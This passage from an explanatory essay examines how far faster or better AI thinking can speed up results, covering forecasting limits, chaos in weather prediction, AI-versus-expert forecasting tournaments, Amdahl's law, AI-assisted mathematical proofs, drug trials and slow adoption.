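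A problem may also look serial only until someone finds a shortcut. The Tower of Hanoi seems to require working through every earlier move, but a simple formula gives any move from its number, so a thousand workers could each write out a different part of the solution at once. Rivest built his puzzle from two secret prime numbers, and anyone who knows them can compute the answer almost immediately, without years of fast computing. A better method also saves computing in chess, where a better engine can match a weaker one that searches many times as much.

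### Do current AI systems think faster than people?

A language model usually produces text much faster than a person can. A commercial service might deliver about 100 tokens a second, or roughly 75 English words. People speak at about 150 words a minute, so the model is about 30 times as fast. A company can often make the same model faster by serving fewer users at once on each machine, but this costs more per token. Larger models are usually slower on the same hardware.

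Words per second is a poor measure of thinking speed, though, because people don't put most of their thoughts into words. Suppose a mathematician solves a problem in ten minutes and a model needs 16,000 tokens to solve it. At 100 tokens a second, the model takes 160 seconds, so it is about four times as fast as the mathematician, not 30 times. If it needed 100,000 tokens, it would be slower than the mathematician, taking almost 17 minutes.

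A high writing speed does not guarantee a quick result, because long tasks can require a very large number of tokens. Models needed at least 30 million tokens for AISI's simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Writing that many tokens at 100 a second would take 83 hours. The real time is probably much shorter, since such budgets normally include text that the model reads, which it can process far faster than it writes.

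Relative speed also varies greatly between tasks. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any language model, but we wouldn't call it a faster thinker in general. Braun's network needs a few seconds to find a chess move that a grandmaster might miss in three minutes. On the METR tasks that models complete, they are usually several times faster than people. But a person may count the mugs without steam in a picture at a glance, while a model reasons at length and gets the number wrong.

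Failures make an overall figure still harder to give, because a fast attempt that fails produces nothing. Suppose a task takes a person six hours. A model spends one hour on each attempt, someone then spends half an hour checking the result, and 35 percent of attempts succeed. That is about the share of four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed in October 2026. If attempts are independent, a correct result takes 2.9 attempts and 4.3 hours on average. The model works six times as fast as the person but delivers finished work only 1.4 times as fast. If it fails on the same tasks every time, it never completes them.

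## Which tasks leave little room for better thinking?

Better thinking cannot remove errors that come from chance, unrecorded facts, or chaos. Some researchers argue that these errors dominate many important tasks and that skilled people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. Forecasting world events is the best test of this claim so far. In 2026 the best AI systems caught up with expert human forecasters but did not clearly surpass them. AI weather models are now more accurate than the older physics-based programs, but the improvement adds less than a day of warning.

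### Is there a best possible learner?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, argued in a series of posts in March 2026 that intelligence has an optimum. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which yields little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. The argument builds on his earlier definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Palermo (2021) explains that Chollet sees intelligence as a "conversion ratio" describing how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skills.

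Such a ratio has a limit. Suppose a hidden rule is one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, and each observation has a yes-or-no result. An observation can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so even a perfect learner needs ten observations. Someone who needs 12 can save only two, while someone who needs 100 could become ten times as efficient. Chollet thinks people are near the optimum, although individuals have not quite reached it. Machines will also have greater speed and perfect memory, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools.

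The economics writer Noah Smith had suggested something similar a year earlier, and he returns to the idea on his blog, Noahpinion. Smith writes that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person if asked where to get lunch. Perhaps nobody can be much better at choosing lunch than a fairly smart ordinary person.

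Even if Chollet is right about the ratio, skill can keep growing, because a learner with a thousand times the experience can learn more even at the same or lower efficiency. Chess programs that learn by playing millions of games against themselves learn much less from each game than a person does, but they still beat every grandmaster. His argument is a good reason to distrust talk of an IQ of 10,000, but it doesn't imply a limit on what a machine can achieve.

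It also leaves open how close people are to the optimum on problems unlike those they evolved to solve. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best on every possible problem. That is weak support, because the theorem gives equal weight to all logically possible problems, including those with no pattern. Towell's stronger argument is that working memory is limited. A person can record 500 quantities in a notebook but consider only about seven at once, and so may miss a pattern that involves hundreds of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which depend on interactions among many parts. Biologists with supercomputers had worked on the problem for decades without solving it.

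### Chance and missing data

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people's limitations hold them back badly in only a few real-world tasks. In many others, they say, the irreducible error is high and people are already "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

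One source of irreducible error is chance. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's real chance is q and a forecaster says p, the average score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the second part depends on the forecaster. If q is 70 percent, a perfect forecaster still averages 0.21, and one who says 60 percent averages 0.22. Correcting the ten-point error improves the score by less than 5 percent.

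But nobody observes q. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best model they had tested and modestly behind the best human forecasters. We can't tell from that score alone whether a perfect forecaster would have got 0.09 or 0.03 on the same questions.

Better thinking also can't make up for missing data. Whether a president resigns next month may depend on a medical diagnosis that only two people know about. The answer is already settled, but an outsider can't deduce it without more information. This limit is central to the investor Clifford Sosin's essay "Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That", which argues that reasoning fills the space between known facts but does not produce new ones. According to Sébastien's *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, reasoning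 can get from the problem to the answer in coding, mathematics and law, where the rules are consistent, but in biology, materials and economies someone has to run the experiment.

AlphaFold partly supports Sosin's view, because it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured. But reasoning can greatly reduce the number of new facts a person needs. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be. Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position on his first night of looking. He still had to observe the planet, but Le Verrier's calculation meant he didn't have to search the whole sky.

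### How chaos limits a forecast

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Even if no chance is involved and the forecaster has measured everything, tiny inaccuracies in the measurements eventually ruin the forecast.

Suppose the error doubles every two days. If it starts at e and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches E, the forecast lasts

2 × log₂(E/e) days

The table assumes that today's starting error is 1 percent of the size that makes a forecast useless.

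| Precision of the starting measurements | Useful length of the forecast |
|---|---|
| Today's | 13 days |
| 10 times better | 20 days |
| 1,000 times better | 33 days |
| 1,000,000 times better | 53 days |

The number of days gained grows logarithmically with precision. A thousandfold gain in precision adds about 20 days, because 1,000 is about ten doublings and each adds two days.

The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, double much faster than errors in large weather systems. More precise measurements leave only these small, fast-growing errors, so each further halving of the starting error extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first halving added two days and each later one added 80 percent as much as the last, ten halvings would add about 9 days, and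 infinitely many would add only 10.

In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used detailed simulations to estimate that a tenfold cut in today's starting error would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days, less than the 6.6 days given by the simple formula. They put the ultimate limit for such forecasts at about two weeks.

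In a chaotic system, a better thinker can estimate the starting state more accurately from the same observations and calculate more accurately what happens next, but neither changes how fast errors double.

### AI weather models

Weather forecasters surpassed unaided human judgment long ago. They now use programs that divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate how air, heat and water move between them. Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet estimated in *The Quiet Revolution of Numerical Weather Prediction* (2015) that the range of useful forecasts had grown by about a day per decade, thanks to faster computers, better methods and more satellites.

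AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of calculating the physics. In *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (2024), Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared one such model, GenCast, with the leading physics-based system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They report that GenCast did better on 97 percent of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast length. It made a 15-day forecast in minutes.

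AI has improved weather forecasts modestly. When ECMWF put its own AI model into daily use in February 2025, it reported gains of up to 20 percent on some measures. If that means errors are 20 percent smaller, and errors double every two days, the AI forecast reaches the same level of error about 15 hours later. Those hours matter when a hurricane is approaching, and they are a lot of progress for a field used to gaining a day per decade. The modest size of the gain also fits the view that there is a nearby limit to how much better thinking can improve forecasts made from the same observations.

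One experiment suggests the limit may be further off. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model* (2025), Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the recorded starting conditions given to GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, until its forecast matched what later happened. This cut ten-day errors by 86 percent on average, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. Forecasters can't do this in practice because it requires knowing the outcome. But if the adjusted conditions were closer to the truth than the recorded ones, better measurement could extend useful forecasts well past two weeks.

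But when Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to a different AI model, its errors fell by at most 21 percent. Much of the adjustment must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. AI models may also make the weather look more predictable than it is by leaving out part of the chaos. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that Huawei's Pangu-Weather model did not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors.

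### AI systems against expert forecasters

World events are harder to forecast with equations, so people have remained the benchmark for longer. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, regularly compares the ten best AI systems in its tournament with ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros. To score a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the AI team gave to the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies by 100. A score of zero means they did equally well. The scores come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the last column converts them into probabilities.

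| Tournament | AI team's average score against Pros | AI probability equivalent to 70% from the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The Pros' lead almost disappeared within a year, and in the two 2026 tournaments it was too small to distinguish from luck. But the summer result's p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so a real lead of up to about 6 points for either side would also fit the data. Individual Pros still took the top four places in the summer ranking, ahead of every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten.

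In a contest open to the public, AI systems have done slightly better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI system called laertes led the Summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August with 661 points, while the best person had 621. AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, had written that language models could not compete with the best people. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that makes an AI forecaster.

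ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who were exceptionally accurate in past forecasting tournaments. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. These questions often require judgment about one-off events. Looking up figures helps more on questions generated from databases, such as those about share prices, and 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on these in preliminary results.

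Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The institute extrapolates from the superforecasters' results in 2024, when they last took part, mostly working alone and rarely updating their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor specifically mention teams in their prediction, and earlier research found teams to be more accurate than individuals.

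Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the markets. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated the August results for 527 ForecastBench entrants, human and AI. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none clearly beat it after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This could mean market prices are already near the limit of possible accuracy. But an entrant could match the market exactly by repeating its price, so a tie is little evidence of independent skill.

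Profits would be better evidence, because a trader can make money consistently only if prices leave out some relevant information. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a company founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander, who met him, believes him. Winning sixteen double-or-nothing bets in a row would produce about the same gain, and the chance of doing so is one in 65,536. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for any one trader's success, but it is more plausible when a great many people are trading and only the winners talk about it. Published records from many AI traders, with every bet logged in advance, would settle whether such profits come from skill or luck.

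Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but the tournaments have barely tested it. Many of the questions are not geopolitical. ForecastBench's market questions include whether Lionel Messi will outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and a Metaculus question asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions, and that researchers need to learn how quickly its performance declines on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

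Parity between AI systems and people doesn't show whether people are near the limit. If people are near it, AI scores should level off about where they are now. If people are well below it, AI systems should soon score well above them. Two tournaments with wide margins of error aren't enough to tell which is right.

### Where does the human level lie?

The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible, but sees no reason for the limit to fall exactly at human performance. Evolution did not select people for accurate forecasts of elections. The apparent limit has also moved before. In 1980, a critic might have placed it at the level of professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified superforecasters who did better, and teams and better ways of combining forecasts then improved on individuals. The project compares putting the limit at today's best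 performance to learning that the fastest person runs 25 miles an hour and concluding that this is the speed of light.

This is a good argument against placing the ceiling at any particular human record, but weaker evidence that there is much room above it. The men's 100-metre record fell many times between 1912 and 2009, but only from 10.6 seconds to 9.58, an improvement of less than 10 percent. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is one of the more plausible cases of a nearby limit, and that the room for improvement "may not be very much".

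What looks like noise to people can still contain a pattern. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the back of the eye. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network could tell which was which about 97 percent of the time. Eye doctors knew of no difference that would let them do this, so an estimate of irreducible error based on their guesses would have been far too high.

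In Noahpinion, Smith suggests that much of the world may follow "cloud laws", regularities that technology can use but that are too complex for a person to grasp or explain. His main example is language. Linguists never found a short set of rules for producing natural conversation, but language models produce it anyway. Smith wonders whether economies, turbulent air and plasma also follow cloud laws. If they do, a team of people cannot substitute for an AI, because each member must simplify what they know before passing it on.

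Language is a favourable example, though, because developers had trillions of words to learn from. A more complex regularity generally takes more examples to learn. The United States has had about a dozen recessions since the Second World War, far too few for anyone to find a law that depends on hundreds of factors, even if one exists. Cloud laws are most promising where data are plentiful or easy to produce, as with air turbulence in a laboratory. Where there are only a few historical cases, Smith's idea is subject to the limit that Sosin describes.

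### How to tell a true ceiling from a human one

Researchers can test whether better thinking would improve forecasts by varying capability and information separately. If much more capable systems are no more accurate with the same information, better thinking probably wouldn't help. If adding information then reduces the error, the problem was missing data.

In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams thousands of facts about each of more than 4,000 American families and asked them to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades at age 15. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple formula with four inputs, and even for the most predictable outcomes they explained only about a fifth of the variation. Many methods reached about the same accuracy, which suggests that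 the data limited them. There could still be a law that predicts these outcomes, because 4,000 families may be too few to learn it from, and today's AI systems did not take part.

A single success on such a test can refute a claimed ceiling, but failures can't fully prove one, because a better method may appear later. The strongest evidence for chance comes from running the same situation more than once. In 2006 Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with a music website. They randomly assigned visitors to eight copies of the site, each with the same 48 songs. Visitors could see how often each song had been downloaded by earlier visitors to their own copy. One song came first in one copy and 40th in another. Nobody, however intelligent, could have predicted both results from knowing only the songs and the audience. Someone who had also seen the first few hundred downloads in each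 copy could have predicted them much better.

Meteorologists can gauge how predictable the weather is by running a model many times from slightly different starting states and seeing how far the forecasts spread apart. Nobody can rerun an election, so for geopolitics the most informative evidence will be whether AI systems from different developers all stop improving at the same score while still improving quickly on other tasks. The test should use new questions, give the systems no market prices to copy, and compare them with teams of superforecasters who can update their forecasts.

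## What holds results back when thinking is fast?

Most projects include slow steps besides thinking, such as running experiments, building machines, recruiting patients or persuading regulators, and these limit what faster thinking can achieve. If thinking takes half of a project's time, even instant thinking would only double its speed. Mathematics has few such steps, and AI has solved some of the field's most famous problems within months. Drug development has many, and better thinking helps there mainly by preventing failures and shortening trials.

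### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to a project made up of thinking and other work. If thinking takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project needs a year of thinking and a year of laboratory work. If thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the thinking takes about nine hours, but the laboratory work still takes a year, so the whole project takes about half as long.

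| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

In the first row, making thinking ten times faster brings most of the possible gain. A further hundredfold speedup adds little because the remaining work is then the bottleneck.

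The law assumes the amount of other work stays the same. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more computing power usually take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Extra thinking can also replace other work. Suppose the year in the laboratory is spent building and testing five prototypes, one after another. If engineers can compare thousands of designs on paper first, they might need only one prototype. The laboratory work would take about ten weeks, and the project would finish ten times as fast instead of twice as fast. So the limit depends on how much physical work better thinking can remove, which the original timetable does not show.

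### When thinking and physical work are complements

Economists describe the same problem with a production function, a formula that gives output from the inputs used. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose tasks people could do remotely, and a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, because someone has to be in the room. With equal weights, a simple version of their formula is

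output = (½P^ρ + ½I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where P is physical input and I is intelligence. The constant ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily more of one input makes up for too little of the other. When the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative. As I grows, I^ρ then shrinks towards zero, and output approaches a fixed multiple of P. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is exactly Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking.

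The table shows how much output rises when only intelligence increases.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the intelligence | 1,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 2.9 times | 17 times | 512 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | none |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | none |

Kording and Marinescu call the levelling off "intelligence saturation". In one of their simulations, AI capital doubles every six months. Wages rise while AI takes over the intelligence tasks, then level off some time after it has taken over all of them.

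Output can still grow enormously before it reaches a limit, as the row for 0.9 shows, so the exact elasticity matters a great deal. Kording and Marinescu take their value from research on how easily American factories substitute machines for workers, which found elasticities of about 0.5 to 0.7. Nobody has measured the elasticity between thinking and physical work across the economy. Kording and Marinescu present the model partly as a way for economists and AI researchers to argue about such numbers instead of about outcomes.

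The elasticity can also change. At the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, 60 percent of workers could work from home, many of them in jobs that had always been done in an office. But American school districts that relied on virtual lessons did significantly worse than others. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology may turn more physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise or remove the limit.

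### "Thinkism" and Amodei's limiting factors

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made an early version of this argument in 2008 on his blog, The Technium. He used "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thinking alone. In his view, no mind could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing research, or produce a working fusion reactor in a day by reviewing past experiments. Kelly did expect AI to speed up discovery, but he rejected the idea of an instant transformation.

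Reading alone can achieve more than Kelly allows. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers described how fish oil affects the blood, while another described related blood problems in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation to the fingers. Hardly anyone had connected the two. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial published three years later found some benefit. Researchers still had to run the trial, but Swanson had worked out what to test by reading.

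Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took a middle position in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagined millions of AI systems, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and asked what the "marginal returns to intelligence" would be. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists the five factors that he expects to hold such systems back:

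- Experiments take real time. Cells, for example, divide at their own pace.
- Some problems need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict well.
- People may resist a change, or the law may require their involvement.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei still expected AI to make progress in biology at least ten times as fast, so that 50 to 100 years of advances would arrive in 5 to 10. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup is possible only if the steps that AI cannot speed up take at most a tenth of the time research takes now. For Amodei's forecast to hold, AI must therefore remove much of the waiting as well as think quickly. He expected this to happen gradually, as AI systems found better experiments and ways around other obstacles.

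### Mathematics needs no laboratory

Mathematics comes close to the case where nearly all the work is thinking. Mathematicians run no trials, and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's AI model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Alpöge's timeline, from a related result by OpenAI on 6 October to the finished proof on 16 November. The week before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters were still predicting 2035. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

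Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Within a day, volunteers had confirmed that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
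- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the fastest independent checker needed less than four minutes and another about 28. By comparison, a team of referees spent about four years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof about the densest way to pack spheres, and said they were only 99 percent certain of it.

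When a proof takes weeks to find and minutes to check, understanding it becomes the slow part. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein began writing a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the second draft has 265 pages and relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not yet prove.

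AI may shorten this stage too. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that it proves the same theorems.

Some uses of the proof can begin before anyone understands it. Mathematicians have published hundreds of works on what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and those consequences became theorems as soon as the proof was checked. Applying the proof's methods to other problems takes more understanding. Williams also raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, in which case AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

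### Drug development has to wait for patients

A new drug must pass tests in cells and animals and then three phases of trials in people. The stage lengths in the table come from *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010), in which Steven Paul and colleagues modelled a typical project. The share of each stage spent on thinking is invented and set fairly high.

| Stage | Years | Assumed share of thinking | Years left if thinking takes no time |
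|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 | 50% | 2.25 |
| Tests in cells and animals | 1.0 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Phase I: safety in a small group | 1.5 | 20% | 1.2 |
| Phase II: first evidence that it works | 2.5 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Phase III: large trials | 2.5 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Review and launch | 1.5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Total | 13.5 | 33% | 9.0 |

Infinitely fast thinking would make this project only 1.5 times as fast. *The Science Acceleration* puts phase III alone at three to five years, which would reduce the gain further. AI can help design a trial and choose patients, but it can't make a drug that takes six months to work show its benefit in a week.

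Better thinking could achieve more by reducing failures. In Paul and colleagues' model, 54 percent of drugs pass phase I, 34 percent of those pass phase II, 70 percent of the remainder pass phase III and 91 percent of those win approval, so only about 12 percent of the drugs that enter trials reach patients. If researchers understood diseases well enough to double the phase II success rate, that figure would rise to about 23 percent. The same trials would produce twice as many drugs a year, although each drug would take as long as before.

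Early evidence of such an improvement is weak. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 80 to 90 percent of molecules discovered with AI passed phase I, well above the usual rate. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent passed, close to the historical average. The sample was small, and the molecules came from older AI systems.

A more effective drug also needs a smaller trial. As a rule of thumb, each of the two groups in a trial needs about 16/d² patients, where d is the drug's benefit divided by the standard deviation between patients. The trial needs 800 patients in total if d is 0.2, but only 200 if d is 0.4. A hospital network that recruits 20 patients a month would fill the smaller trial in 10 months instead of 40. Amodei similarly argues that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, so it takes a large study to detect their benefit.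 However, ruling out rare side effects takes many patients no matter how well the drug works. Even if no patient suffers a particular side effect, researchers need about 3,000 patients to be reasonably sure that it affects fewer than one person in 1,000.

Institutions can shorten the waiting without any better thinking. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, so the design took less than 1 percent of the time. The rest took 11 months instead of many years because companies and governments overlapped the trial phases, paid for manufacturing before the results were in, and tested the vaccine while infections were common. (The design was quick because researchers had worked on related viruses and vaccines for years.)

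*Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes a smaller case at Capable, a company that aims to speed up drug discovery with AI. Capable shortened its timeline by building its own facility for animal experiments, getting its protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. None of these steps required AI, though an AI system might have suggested them.

Simulations could replace some experiments. Car makers can simulate many crashes before wrecking a real car because engineers know how metal bends. A simulated patient would be much less reliable, because nobody knows in enough detail how the body responds to a new drug. Researchers learn much of what they do know from experiments and trials.

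### Slow adoption and speed limits

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even after an invention works, people will take decades to start using it wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions by predicting what people will do or what will happen to them, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. A more complex system for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospital use. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could expand testing only as fast as was safe.

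The AI Futures Project replies that this evidence comes from the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users determine the pace. Language models spread even when hospitals and law firms don't buy specialised systems. In one study, 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a 2024 survey found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The forecasters also think the few early adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models, although the supply of computing power limits their research.

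Many people can use AI without spending much time on it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of influence, because an official could get the figures for a national tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session.

The two sides also disagree about how fast AI systems can learn from the world. Narayanan and Kapoor see hard limits in areas such as drug testing and economic policy, because society won't allow unlimited experiments on people. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some with only 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. It argues that self-driving cars took decades because current AI needs far more data than a person does, and it sees no reason why that need couldn't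 fall to the human level or below.

This reply is strong on learning but weaker on proving that a driver is safe. People accept a teenager's short driving test partly because they have a century of statistics on human drivers, and a new kind of driver has no such record. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, while 10,000 cars would take about six weeks. Running many tests at once can therefore remove most of the delay, but only for someone who can pay for the cars and get permission to put them on the road.

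In the *Science* editorial *Ten times faster is not 10 times better*, the sociologist Nelson (2025) defends some of the slow steps. She was responding to a proposal by two US senators to make American science ten times faster by 2030. Nelson argues that strict safety standards help drug companies succeed, because people trust the results. If she is right, a company that skipped its trials would finish sooner but sell less. Her argument applies less to delays that add no information, such as the months a finished application waits for a reviewer.

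### Have discoveries accelerated?

If thinking is the main bottleneck in a field, discoveries there should speed up as AI improves. In August 2026, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* looked for this speedup in public records. The clearest speedup was in finding software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker might exploit.

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | In 2026, up to the date shown |
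|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) |

AI gets credit in reports for many of the new vulnerabilities found in cURL and OpenSSL, but for only 11 percent of those found in Firefox and about 1 percent of those found in Microsoft's products. Researchers may have used AI without mentioning it, or companies may have spent more on ordinary searches because they feared attackers with AI.

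The effect on attacks was much smaller. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45 percent over the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10 percent. Attacks can follow a disclosure by months or years, so the gap may narrow.

METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated too, though less clearly. Researchers posted 743 papers on combinatorics in July, up from 377 in January, and AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic progress, including the strength of the chess engine Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model. This surprised METR, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI method beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried.

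Some of these findings went out of date within months. METR had listed six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems as open, but OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. One of the seven flat measures was the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered the best known value by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. Andreas Maier describes what followed in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). In October OpenAI published a method that lowered the value to 2.25, a fall about 50 times as large, and outside researchers have since proved that result again. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 2.25 and so cannot be lowered further.

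A computer can easily check nearly all of these results, so slow experiments can't explain why METR's measures differed. METR suggests instead that people may have spent more on AI searches for vulnerabilities, that AI may suit some problems better than others, and that AI companies may keep better algorithms secret.

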